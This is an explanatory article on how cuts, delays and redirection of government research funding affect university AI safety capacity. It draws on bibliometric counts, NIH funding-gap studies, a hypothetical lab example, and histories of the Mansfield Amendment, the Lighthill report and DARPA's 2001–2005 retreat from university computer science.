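# How political swings in state research funding affect university AI safety research

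## How university AI safety research is paid for

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. In alignment, one of its main branches, researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Evaluation researchers measure what systems can do, including dangerous abilities, and how they behave. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model, and adversarial robustness researchers work on systems that behave correctly even when someone tries to make them fail.

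Companies, nonprofit organisations and universities all do AI safety research. University researchers depend partly on government grants, which in the United States come mainly from the National Science Foundation (NSF), and elected politicians decide how much the granting agencies can spend. When politicians cut, delay or redirect that money, they change academic AI safety capacity, meaning the people, equipment, computing access and stable teams that universities have for alignment and evaluation research. The definition includes stable teams because much of a group's knowledge is held by its members, who remember which experiments failed and why the code looks as it does. Replacing a student who has three years' experience takes three years of training, compared with weeks to buy a new server.

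### The size of the field

Capacity is hard to measure directly, so most estimates count papers. The newest is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. It used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. It found 999 safety papers at the two conferences it could cover for 2026, or 8.3% of all papers accepted there. It found 744 (6.1%) across all three conferences in 2025, and nine in 2019. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, covered ten conferences and found 1,282 safety papers in 2025, or 6.4%, up from 34 in 2020. The two shares for 2025 are close, but both counts used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so they could share the same errors.

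The growth is uneven. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva's count. Tests for dangerous abilities, work on deceptive models, methods for controlling untrustworthy models and research on biological risk together account for 28 papers out of 2,182. Some of this work appears only in reports and blog posts, which conference counts miss. Even so, probably few academic groups work in these areas, so losing one or two would matter more there than in the field as a whole.

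The best source for ranking universities is the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. Carnegie Mellon leads the tables in ETO's *AI safety* with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024, followed by Tsinghua (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), MIT (452), Stanford (445) and Berkeley (412). These numbers are much larger than the conference counts because ETO includes a much broader range of work. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that the field has no standard definition, so its staff wrote their own. An older estimate, from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, was about 45,000 articles worldwide for 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research.

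*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared six American universities with five AI companies. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities contributed to 795 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, and the companies to 383. The universities still have a clear lead when each institution gets credit only for its share of the authors. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. The comparison leaves out every other university, so it understates academic output, though probably not academic influence.

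Dedicated safety nonprofits are prominent but account for a shrinking share of the total. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs trainees with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation tracked in the LessWrong analysis. But only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 retrieved for the analysis had a link to any tracked organisation or specialist safety funder, though the method misses some links. Most of the growth is coming from researchers outside the specialist network, many of whom presumably work in ordinary computer science departments on ordinary computer science grants. If so, general research budgets matter at least as much to the field as dedicated safety programmes.

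Headcounts are less precise. Organisations devoted to technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worldwide in 2025, and most of the university groups among them had between three and twenty people. That total leaves out academics who study the same problems but don't call their work AI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that over 500 people at companies work "in some sense" on adjusting the behaviour of models during and after training. It also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large developers.

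Universities may also matter because they connect researchers. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by doctoral students, mapped who wrote with whom across 200 AI safety papers chosen by hand. Elite universities were at the centre of the network, while the big company labs published a lot but collaborated less with outsiders. One reader objected that fellowship programmes, which borrow mentors from elsewhere, might make universities look more central than they are.

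### From appropriation to payroll

A federal grant begins with an appropriation, the sum that Congress votes for an agency to spend. The agency invites proposals, asks outside experts to review them and chooses which to fund. It then makes an obligation, a binding commitment of money to a particular grant. The university formally receives the award, and a professor, called the principal investigator, directs the work.

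How much NSF commits at the start depends on the type of award. Under a standard grant, it agrees to a set level of support for a set period, according to its *Award & Continued Support*. Under a continuing grant, it agrees to fund only an initial period, usually a year, and states that it intends to pay for more if funds are available and the results justify it. Each further instalment needs the approval of the NSF programme officer in charge and, under the older rules in NSF's *Standard and Continuing Grants*, a progress report at least three months before the current period ends. A four-year continuing grant may therefore start with only one year of committed money. An agency that runs short can withhold the rest without formally terminating the grant.

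Most NSF appropriations also expire after a limited period. An investigator who falls behind can ask for a no-cost extension, which gives more time but no more money. However, according to NSF's *Chapter VI*, extending the grant does not extend the life of the funds.

Most of a grant is spent on people. It covers doctoral students' stipends and usually their tuition, along with the salaries of postdocs, who have finished a doctorate and work on temporary contracts. American professors typically hold nine-month contracts, so grants also pay part of their summer salary. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, says in *Trump’s budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn* (Goldman, 2025) that universities often pay only a small part of the salaries of doctoral students and postdocs, sometimes just 5–10%, and grants pay the rest. AI groups also need money to buy or rent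 processors.

In addition to these direct costs, grants pay for indirect costs, or overhead, which cover buildings, administration and shared services. The Trump administration tried to cap overhead payments in 2025, and the courts blocked the cap, as *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations* recounts. Cho defended overhead by arguing that universities do not have to do federally supported research, and that without the reimbursement some might focus on teaching instead.

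### How the money stops

Termination means the agency ends a grant early. Agencies used to do this rarely, mostly after misconduct or other serious violations, according to *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, a survey of American researchers. In 2025 they terminated thousands of grants. In some notices, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, gave as its reason that the award "no longer effectuates agency priorities", whatever the researcher was working on.

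A suspension stops payments without ending the grant. It can be harder to manage than a termination because the professor does not know whether to let people go or ask them to wait. A termination is not always final. In *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations*, Jaramillo and Harkness (2026) tracked doctoral fellowships that NIH terminated and found that many then went through freezes, appeals and reinstatements, which prolonged the students' uncertainty.

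Funding can be delayed without anyone deciding against a group. When an agency lays off staff, it reviews proposals more slowly, and money it fully intends to pay arrives late. Non-renewal is even less noticeable. The agency closes a programme to new proposals and does not replace it, but existing grants run to their normal end, so laboratories feel the loss two or three years after the decision. Redirection moves money to other subjects and may not reduce the agency's budget, so a safety group can lose its income in a year when total spending on AI rises.

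### Why a gap of months can cost years

The best evidence on funding gaps comes from medicine. A standard NIH grant runs for four or five years, after which the investigator must compete to renew it. Between 2005 and 2018, over a fifth of successful renewals were paid more than 30 days late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) compares laboratories whose renewals were paid late with those paid on time. Because every laboratory in the comparison had won renewal, weak science is unlikely to explain later differences between the two groups.

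In laboratories with a single grant of this type, a late renewal made staff 3 percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to disappear from American employment records. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs, and 70% of the additional trainees who disappeared had left the country. The effect lasted at least five years. Professors' employment did not measurably change, presumably because their universities kept paying them. Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that the harm occurs early, while people are deciding whether to wait. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023), an earlier study of the same grants, shows how this happens. Interrupted laboratories cut spending by half over about 15 months, and by more than 90% in the worst month, mostly by paying staff less or not at all.

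A second grant made nearly all the difference: Tham and colleagues found no effect on employment in laboratories that had more than one.

These results may not fully apply to AI. Computer scientists who lose a university post can often move to a well-paid company job, so fewer would drop out of work or take the 20% fall in earnings that the biomedical staff suffered. This makes things worse for the university, because its staff have better jobs to leave for.

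### A worked example

A hypothetical laboratory has four doctoral students and a four-year grant of $1.2 million, or $300,000 a year. Each student costs $45,000 a year in stipend, tuition and insurance, for a total of $180,000. The remaining $120,000 covers the professor's summer salary ($20,000), computing and travel ($20,000), and overhead ($80,000).

The agency terminates the grant at the end of month 26, after the laboratory has spent $650,000, and does not pay the remaining $550,000. The department can offer $30,000 of bridge money and one teaching post. A student costs $3,750 a month, so the bridge money supports one student for eight months. A new grant starts nine months after the old one ends, and a doctorate here takes 60 months.

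| Student | Months completed at the termination | Months still needed | Support during the gap | Situation when the new grant starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 8 | Bridge money | Graduated a month earlier |
| B | 40 | 20 | Teaching post | Still there, four or five months behind |
| C | 28 | 32 | None | Working at a company |
| D | 16 | 44 | None | In another research group, on another subject |

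The professor now has money but only one student. If the termination fell in January, the new grant starts in October, just after the yearly intake of doctoral students, so replacements for C and D cannot begin until the following September. Three years after the termination, they will reach the stage D had reached, and a year later the stage C had reached. Hiring a postdoc or taking over a student from another group would shorten the wait. C and D still have their skills, and C may do safety research at the company, but the university no longer has them. Keeping both through the gap would have cost $67,500, less than 6% of the original grant.

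If the agency had instead suspended the grant and reinstated it after the same nine months, the $550,000 would have come back, but C and D probably would not have returned.

Nine months is fairly quick, since one NIH institute tells applicants to expect 8 to 20 months between a successful application and the arrival of the money. It is also optimistic to assume that the department can help during a funding shock, a sudden and unplanned change in the money available to a field, a funder or a university. A shock can hit many laboratories on a campus at once, and all of them turn to the same bridge fund. In March 2025 the University of Pennsylvania responded to federal cuts with a campus-wide hiring freeze, one of several cases in *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*.

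### Five tests of substitution

When state funding ends, a foundation, a company, a different agency or another country's government may step in. Whether the new money really replaces the old (substitution) depends on how much there is, how quickly it arrives, how long it lasts, what work it permits and how much independence researchers keep.

The test of amount compares the new money with everything the old grant covered, including computing and overhead. Foundations set their own overhead rates. A programme's total budget can be misleading, since $50 million spread over a hundred new projects may give nothing to the groups that lost their grants. To pass the test of speed, the money must arrive before people leave. According to the NIH evidence, that means within weeks or a few months, so even a generous grant can fail if it takes a year to award.

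The length of a grant matters because a doctorate takes about five years. A one-year gift in month 27 would have supported student B most of the way to a degree, but student D would have needed more money with nearly three years left. Short grants also change what people study. Most of the researchers who raised the subject in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* thought that time-limited funding endangered good science because it favours projects with quick results. One disagreed and thought deadlines made people work harder.

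The work permitted depends on which subjects the new funder will pay for. Companies and universities already choose different subjects. Strauss and colleagues counted 53 academic papers on misinformation and 8 from companies, and found that only academics now study bias in generative models. Research on subjects like these could shrink even if company money replaced state money dollar for dollar.

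Independence means a laboratory's control over its research questions, its data and the decision to publish. It matters most in evaluation research, where the funder may own the system being tested. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships with AI companies typically restrict access and require the company's approval before publication. Under those terms, the company could block publication of a result it disliked, even if the laboratory had kept all four of its students.

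## The Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report, 1969–1974

American universities funded their AI research mainly with defense money, most of it from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The defense department set up the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and renamed it DARPA in 1972. Around 1970 Congress began to question what the military was getting for its research money, and in Britain a research council commissioned a review that harshly criticized much of the field. ARPA became much more selective about what it funded. Many accounts blame the congressional scrutiny and the British review for a first "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, but the evidence for a general slump is weak.

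### How ARPA paid for AI

In 1957 John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started MIT's AI project with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, all promised verbally by the director of a military-funded laboratory. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, dates the shift to larger-scale funding to 1962, when ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). The office's budget for all computing research rose from $9 million that year to $23 million in 1970.

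To fund an idea, an IPTO programme manager had to convince two people, the head of the office and the director of ARPA. Proposals did not go to outside reviewers. Contracts ran for several years, so doctoral students could count on support until they finished. The office preferred to fund teams, and Robert Taylor, who took it over in 1966, could not remember ever funding one person's work. IPTO also let teams choose many of their own problems. Project MAC, an MIT programme on sharing one computer among many users, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

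Most of the AI money went to MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation. Nine other universities formed a second tier. According to the National Research Council, this concentration gave a few groups the size and stability for large projects, but graduates could rarely continue the same research at another university. AI research could therefore continue in few other places if ARPA withdrew its support. Biomedical laboratories with a single grant suffered most from late renewals, and the leading AI groups were in a similar position, with much larger sums at stake.

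ARPA had started to tighten its funding terms before Congress acted. New leaders reviewed all its projects in late 1967 and early 1968 and told office directors to steer the work towards defense needs. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts became head of IPTO and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line and subprogrammes. Managers then had to justify AI spending to the defense department, the administration and Congress, which they had not needed to do when AI was a third of a larger programme.

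### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, Congress passed a military procurement act that included the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield. Section 203 of the act allowed the defense department to fund a research project only if it had a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Science for the People, the magazine of a scientists' group that grew out of the campus protests, links the amendment to opposition to the Vietnam War and to academics' work for the Pentagon. The war was also straining the Pentagon's research budgets.

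In early 1970 the magazine Physics Today reported that some university researchers feared the amendment would force them to call their work militarily relevant to keep their grants, and then to explain to militant students why they had taken military money for work they used to call "pure". Others welcomed the prospect of less military influence on academic science.

Section 203 covered only money authorised by that act, for fiscal year 1970. A 1988 act wrote a looser requirement into permanent law, under which the defense secretary needed only to judge that research had a "potential relationship" to a military function (U.S. Code, 2011).

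Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to check how the department had applied his rule. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* gives these results for basic research:

| Agency | Projects reviewed | Disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 |
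| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 |

About half of the 434 disqualified projects had fiscal 1970 funding, which totaled $8.8 million, or roughly 2% of the money available for basic research that year. GAO pointed out that this figure understates the loss, because the military had funded most of the projects in instalments over several years, in some cases more than ten, and would probably have kept supporting many of them. The Air Force dropped 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects.

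The Defense Department had not defined "direct and apparent", so decisions depended on who reviewed the project. Navy scientists rejected five of 200 physics projects, and their superiors raised the number of rejections to 47. Officials told GAO that almost any project could pass if it was described with the right phrases. ARPA interpreted the rule most loosely, and approved a project worth nearly $9.6 million to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists. It argued, among other things, that the tools could help explain why a few fighter pilots in Korea had become aces. GAO thought NSF might be a more suitable funder.

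The amendment therefore did not directly end any ARPA project, but it affected research through the decisions of the people who managed the money. An Air Force official explained in Physics Today in July 1970 that the sums in doubt under section 203 were far smaller than the budget cuts the Air Force already had to make, so it used the section mainly to decide where to cut. Managers also tried to follow the intent of Congress, not just the letter of the law. In January 1970, ARPA's director ordered that every request for a new or extended project include a section on its military relevance.

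Some programme managers thought they could comply with the amendment just by rewriting project descriptions, and the National Research Council believes they were often right. But it concludes that the amendment and the political mood behind it shortened the time horizon of government research for years. George Heilmeier, who came from industry to run DARPA from 1975 to 1977, put more weight on applications and formal management. One programme manager remembered heavy pressure in the 1970s for work that "looked like it had a short applications horizon". University computer scientists complained of the same pressure when DARPA cut their funding in 2001–2005.

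### What happened to ARPA's AI money

ARPA's AI funding for the three main university centres, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, did not "even diminish much", according to the National Research Council, although the agency asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. IPTO had originally classified all its computing research as basic. By the early 1970s more than half of its budget was in the next category, "exploratory development", which also received most of the budget growth after 1971. Some of this shift may have been relabelling, but IPTO's budget for basic research fell during the decade, and the defense department's total funding for mathematics and computer science reached a twenty-year low in 1975.

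Robotics did worse. SRI made lasting advances in automated planning and machine vision while building Shakey, a mobile robot, but still came under heavy criticism when its funder's expectations changed. After a Defense Department panel reviewed the AI programme, DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt SRI, which had committed much of its effort to the field.

The clearest loss was in speech recognition. In 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, Roberts started a programme to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue the programme for another five. He had wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000 words from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies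 ran the main projects.

Five years later Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the targets and may have exceeded them. This is uncertain because the researchers and DARPA had not fully agreed beforehand how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years. J.C.R. Licklider, IPTO's first head, thought the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuous enough demonstration to save it.

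DARPA did not renew the programme, and it did not return to speech research on a large scale until 1984. Meanwhile, IBM kept working on the problem and made important advances in statistical methods. James and Janet Baker had gone to Carnegie Mellon because of the DARPA programme. After finishing their doctorates in 1975, they joined IBM, one of the very few places then working on large-vocabulary continuous speech recognition. They left in 1979, impatient with IBM's reluctance to develop simpler products, and joined an Exxon subsidiary. Exxon abandoned the business less than three years later, so they founded Dragon Systems. The company won its first DARPA speech contract in 1986 and became a leader in dictation software.

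The Bakers left before the programme ended, so its closure didn't force them out. But their careers show where a researcher could continue this work in those years, which was mostly in companies. Company money came immediately and lasted long enough to keep the research going, but the companies set the terms. Universities kept some capacity, since Carnegie Mellon and MIT both took part when DARPA returned. The naval research office had also sponsored reports on what the first programme had achieved and where it had failed, which may have saved some knowledge that would otherwise have left with its staff. When DARPA restarted the work, managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

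### How much NSF took over

Some officials thought the amendment was partly meant to move basic research to civilian agencies. The government asked Congress for a larger NSF budget for fiscal 1971, partly so that the agency could take over good projects that the military had dropped. Several of the Defense Department's basic research programmes in computer science moved to NSF.

NSF's computing office raised its spending on basic research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, which the National Research Council calls "incomplete compensation" for the defense cuts. Meanwhile, the office lost its education programmes to another part of NSF. Its total budget halved between 1972 and 1973, to $10 million, and did not return to $20 million until 1981. By 1977, though, NSF was the largest federal funder of basic research in computer science, and it had begun to put more into AI as DARPA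 withdrew from basic research in the field.

NSF also paid for research differently. It relied on peer review, mostly supported individual researchers, and had to consider how its grants were spread around the country. That system suited a professor with a good theoretical idea much better than a robotics laboratory that needed engineers, expensive equipment and a dozen people working on one machine. Even if NSF had replaced every lost dollar, it probably would not have kept the large ARPA teams together.

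### The Lighthill report

In Britain the pressure came from inside the research system. The Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of university science, wanted advice on requests for AI money, and in 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill to provide it. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids and had no background in AI. He later estimated that the work took him 39 working days, for a fee of £491.40. He listed about 50 people he had consulted, including McCarthy and Minsky.

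His report divided AI into three categories:

- **A** was advanced automation, in which researchers built machines for practical jobs.
- **B** was the "bridge" between the other two, and consisted mostly of building robots.
- **C** was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system.

Lighthill saw value in A and C where researchers had tied their work closely to a practical or biological problem. He was much more dismissive of B, and doubted that it unified the field as its supporters believed. He also found failures in A. Theorem-proving programs had disappointed because the number of possible steps grows so fast with a problem's difficulty that a faster computer hardly helps, an effect called the combinatorial explosion. He praised SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for following English instructions about toy blocks, but added that "one swallow does not make a summer".

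In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian of science Agar used Lighthill's papers to trace how he reached this verdict. Agar argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He also found that the SRC had given Lighthill some direction at the outset, although the report looked independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. Lighthill's belief about what science is for and the council's reluctance to spend therefore probably shaped the report before he looked at any results. His belief was close to the principle behind section 203, although no war or protest movement had led him to it.

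The SRC published the survey in 1973 with comments from four other scientists, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, objected that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software. He thought AI was scientifically valuable because it made researchers state theories of thinking precisely enough to test. Donald Michie, the best-known champion of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, was the most hostile, and complained into the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. McCarthy rejected the three categories. But they had some precedent in the field. Agar found that Michie himself had drawn a very similar map for the SRC in the mid-1960s, with a bridge marked by a question mark.

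Edinburgh, the main centre of British AI, suffered most from the report, but it was already divided. Other departments with heavy teaching loads resented the AI group for having so much talent and publicity while doing so little teaching. Richard Gregory and Longuet-Higgins both left, and Lighthill blamed the internal difficulties. In a 1982 letter, he said the report had allowed the university to reorganise, after which the main AI work went on very well while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Michie accepted early retirement that year.

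Lighthill was defending his own report, and other evidence from 1982 suggests his account was too favourable. That October, Needham and another Cambridge academic, Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, reviewed British AI research and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, so the department probably lacked some of what it needed. The university had kept an AI group through the reorganisation, but nine years after the report a reviewer who had agreed with Lighthill was asking for it to be rebuilt.

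According to the National Research Council, the Lighthill report also raised doubts about American AI funding and led the defense department to set up the panel that preceded DARPA's move away from robotics. James Fleck, a sociologist who studied the field, thought the report had considerably sharpened the focus of AI research. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran IPTO, disagreed, saying "it didn't affect this country."

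### Was there an AI winter?

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues that the first AI winter never happened. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, describes steady growth through the 1970s despite the field's failures. Membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI section, the main American professional group for the field, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Publishers brought out AI textbooks, and universities made AI a normal part of computer science degrees. According to the podcast network TWiT, Haigh accepts that there was a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and he attributes the story of a deep freeze mostly to people at a few privileged laboratories that had lost easy government money.

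The membership figures rule out a general loss of interest. They are weaker evidence about research capacity, because someone can join a professional group without having a laboratory, a grant or a student. A downturn at three universities also matters more when those universities hold most of the field's money and train many of its researchers. But the National Research Council found that their funding barely fell, which suggests that they lost freedom more than income.

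Some historians who accept that something went wrong stress politics. Their best evidence is the timing of the amendment and the lasting pressure on managers to show results. But ARPA had begun its own search for military relevance two years before the amendment, and it approved every project it reviewed under section 203. It then committed $15 million to speech research in 1971, which is hard to explain if Congress had frightened it away from ambitious AI. The Lighthill report cannot have started the American tightening either, because it came out four years after Roberts put AI on a formal footing.

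Others blame the researchers for promising too much. Early successes had led them to bold predictions, which became exaggerated as they reached the public, and the combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle that few had taken seriously enough. This explanation fits some cases better than others. HARPY came close to its target or passed it, and the funding ended anyway. At SRI the achievements lasted, but the funder's definition of success had changed. Unmet promises probably made AI vulnerable to cuts, while politics and management determined which projects had to show results quickly.

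Haigh places the real winter in the late 1980s, after what *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, calls a government-funded bubble. DARPA had announced a huge programme, Strategic Computing, in 1983. Federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share for applied research rose from 58% to 69%. About half or more of Strategic Computing's money went to industry. A university group hoping for a return to the loose grants of the 1960s would have found far more money available by then, but most of it was for building things the military had asked for.

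## DARPA's retreat from university computer science, 2001–2005

Between fiscal 2001 and fiscal 2004, DARPA's spending on computer science rose from $546 million to $583 million, but the amount it paid to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39% of the total to 21%. DARPA never announced a cut, and its director, Anthony Tether, denied that anyone had decided to make one. Money moved away from universities as research projects turned into construction projects and more of the work became classified. DARPA also attached conditions to its contracts that some professors would not accept.

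DARPA compiled the figures in spring 2005 for the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. *DARPA Comes Down to Earth* (2005) and other press reports included them that April. Tether also gave them in his written testimony for a May hearing, which the House Committee on Science printed in *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005).

These figures are estimates, because DARPA did not budget by academic discipline. Its staff reviewed more than 400 projects and picked out those with a significant computer science component. They counted only universities that held contracts directly. Universities in all fields received another $75 million as subcontractors in 2003, so if more computer scientists were working as subcontractors by 2004, the real fall was smaller than 43%. But data from the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and research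 laboratories, show a similar trend. DARPA's share of funding for leading computer science departments fell by about half between 1999 and 2004. Some of that decline may have started before Tether arrived in June 2001.

### What DARPA stopped paying universities for

DARPA gave the Senate staff a breakdown of the main losses:

| Programme | Paid to universities, 2001 | Paid to universities, 2004 | DARPA's explanation |
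|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $67 million | $14 million | The work moved from research to building a supercomputer |
| Intelligent software | About $28 million | About $8 million | The tools were ready for use in military command systems |
| Information assurance (computer security) | $20 million | $4 million | More of the work was classified |
| Asymmetric threats (predicting and preventing terrorism) | $11–12 million | None | Congress cancelled the programme |

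These losses add up to about $100 million, slightly more than the net fall of $91 million, so universities must have gained a little elsewhere. More than half of the losses were in supercomputing, where most of the money now went to manufacturers such as Sun, IBM and Cray. Only about $16 million of the losses resulted directly from classification, but DARPA's classified computing budget grew markedly in these years, and universities, which generally do not do classified research, got none of it.

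Elected politicians directly caused only one of the four losses. Total Information Awareness, a DARPA plan to find terrorists by searching large collections of data, alarmed many people who cared about privacy. The Computing Research Association reported at the time that Congress had barred further research on it and closed the office in charge. This cut nearly $80 million from DARPA's 2004 computer science budget, including the universities' $11–12 million. The other losses came from executive branch decisions influenced by the September 2001 attacks and the Iraq war. A DARPA spokeswoman said the agency was right to put more into "quick reaction" projects that could produce useful prototypes soon.

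The funding loss closest to AI was in intelligent software, much of it research on software agents. DARPA said this research had matured, which may well be true. But if support ends when research matures, a university group can lose its funding by succeeding, unless the agency starts new research at an earlier stage.

### Conditions on the money that remained

The dispute over publication centred on a programme called Network Embedded Systems Technology, which developed networks of small sensors that could track soldiers and tanks. Deborah Estrin, who led sensor research at UCLA, said that DARPA had asked for all public links to the programme's software to be removed. The contract had specified open-source release. She had no DARPA money for the first time in 15 years. At Berkeley, Edward Lee agreed not to publish a final report, although he told officials that the data were already widely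 available.

DARPA replied that academics could still publish their concepts, findings and algorithms, and that it meant to protect only the source code and the military applications. It also pointed out that it had spent $26.1 million on universities in this programme, compared with the $18.8 million it had planned. The higher spending doesn't contradict the professors, since DARPA acknowledged that it had reduced some university projects while increasing others, and a programme can place more restrictions on universities even while giving them more money.

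Many DARPA grants barred professors from employing students who were not American citizens. This was a serious obstacle in computer science, where many researchers came from abroad. A professor with a mostly foreign group would have had to hire new people for the project or turn the money down. Leonard Kleinrock of UCLA, who had helped develop the internet's forerunner, the Arpanet, turned down such a grant.

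DARPA also reviewed projects every 12 to 18 months and could stop them at each review. Tether described these "go/no-go" decisions as a sensible way to manage risk. The programme manager works out what has to be true, in order, for the project to work, and funds each step only after the previous one has succeeded. He compared this to making students pass exams before they get a degree. By contrast, William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering and a former head of NSF's computing directorate (CISE), told the House Committee on Science that in the 1970s and early 1980s DARPA monitored his work but accepted that results might take five or ten years.

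Tether's method suits projects whose steps are known in advance. It is harder to apply when researchers don't yet know the second step, and it makes it difficult to promise a doctoral student five years of support. Stephen Keckler, a university chip researcher, had DARPA grants that came up for renewal every two years, which he called "a very short horizon" in IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge*. He also thought universities did more confined and less creative research as subcontractors.

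Tether answered that nobody had to accept these terms, because DARPA also gave basic research grants that ran for two or three years with few conditions. Its basic research budget had tripled, from $54.9 million in 1999 to $169.9 million in 2005, and the universities' share of it had grown. But universities got nearly four times as much from DARPA's applied research and technology development accounts as from basic research, and the reviews, secrecy and export controls applied mostly to those accounts. Basic research funding could therefore grow quickly while computer science departments lost money overall.

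### NSF as the replacement

Many computer scientists turned to NSF. Its computing directorate, CISE, received about 2,000 proposals in 1999 and 6,500 in 2004, and its success rate fell from 31% to 16%, the lowest of any NSF directorate. CISE's director, Peter Freeman, attributed part of the increase in proposals to the decline in Pentagon support.

The size of that part is unknown. The 24 top computer science departments had added nearly 300 professors in four years, a 27% increase, and researchers in physics, biology and other fields had also begun applying to CISE. CISE had meanwhile decided to make larger grants, which left money for fewer of them. The success rate would probably have fallen even if DARPA had changed nothing.

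It also makes NSF's response look worse than it was. At these rates, CISE would have funded roughly 620 proposals in 1999 and 1,040 in 2004. In the government's accounts for networking and information technology research, NSF's budget rose by $160 million between 2002 and the 2006 request, while DARPA's fell by $87 million. Tether said some of DARPA's fall was an accounting effect. NSF's increase also had limits, since Wulf said about half of CISE's budget supported computing for other sciences. Still, NSF did better at replacing the amount of lost funding than it had in the early 1970s. Its money arrived in the same years that DARPA's declined, and it left researchers free to choose their own problems.

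NSF was less able to replace DARPA's way of choosing projects, because its peer reviewers tended to be more cautious than DARPA's programme managers. Applicants also become cautious when five out of six proposals fail. Wulf said that his colleagues were spending more time writing proposals, resubmitting rejected ones and offering "more incremental and less bold ideas". He had no data on this, but he had run CISE and was still in close touch with the field.

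Large university prototypes were probably especially vulnerable. DARPA had often paid universities to build working versions of radical ideas, which pressured defense contractors to take the ideas seriously. NSF had funded some large centres through its five-year Information Technology Research programme, but made the last of those grants in 2004.

Computer security suffered most. NSF became the main funder of university research in the field, but it could support only about 8% of proposals to its Cyber Trust programme. In early 2005 the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC), a panel of outside experts, estimated that American universities had fewer than 250 active computer security specialists. It warned that funding was moving from long-term civilian research to short-term, often secret military work, and that other agencies had not filled the gap. It recommended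 giving NSF another $90 million a year.

Computer security was growing even so. Wulf estimated in 2001 that the field produced seven new doctorates a year, and by 2005 his estimate was perhaps 20. He thought steady funding mattered as much as the amount, because the best researchers avoid subjects that look like a fad. The same would apply to the less common kinds of AI safety research.

### Tether and his critics

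The best-known criticism of DARPA came from two computer science professors, Lazowska and Patterson, in a May 2005 editorial in Science, which they expanded as *Computing Research*. They argued that DARPA had stopped pushing the leading edge of research and was now "bridging the gap" between basic research and usable technology, leaving NSF to support long-term work almost alone. Their main example was TCP, a core internet protocol that DARPA had funded in the 1970s. Both men sat on PITAC, which Lazowska co-chaired, so the editorial and the committee's report are not fully independent criticisms. However, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about microchip research, writing that DARPA's withdrawal had "created a vacuum".

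Tether thought computer scientists felt entitled to the funding they were used to. He said DARPA existed to solve military problems, and those problems increasingly called for teams from several disciplines, so computer science received a smaller share. He showed the committee that DARPA's funding at selected universities had been roughly constant and that the agency paid universities about $450 million a year across all fields. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, replied that Tether had shown total university funding and total computer science funding, when the complaint was about funding for computer science at universities. Tether also had little evidence that the money had gone to work across disciplines, which he had inferred largely from university websites.

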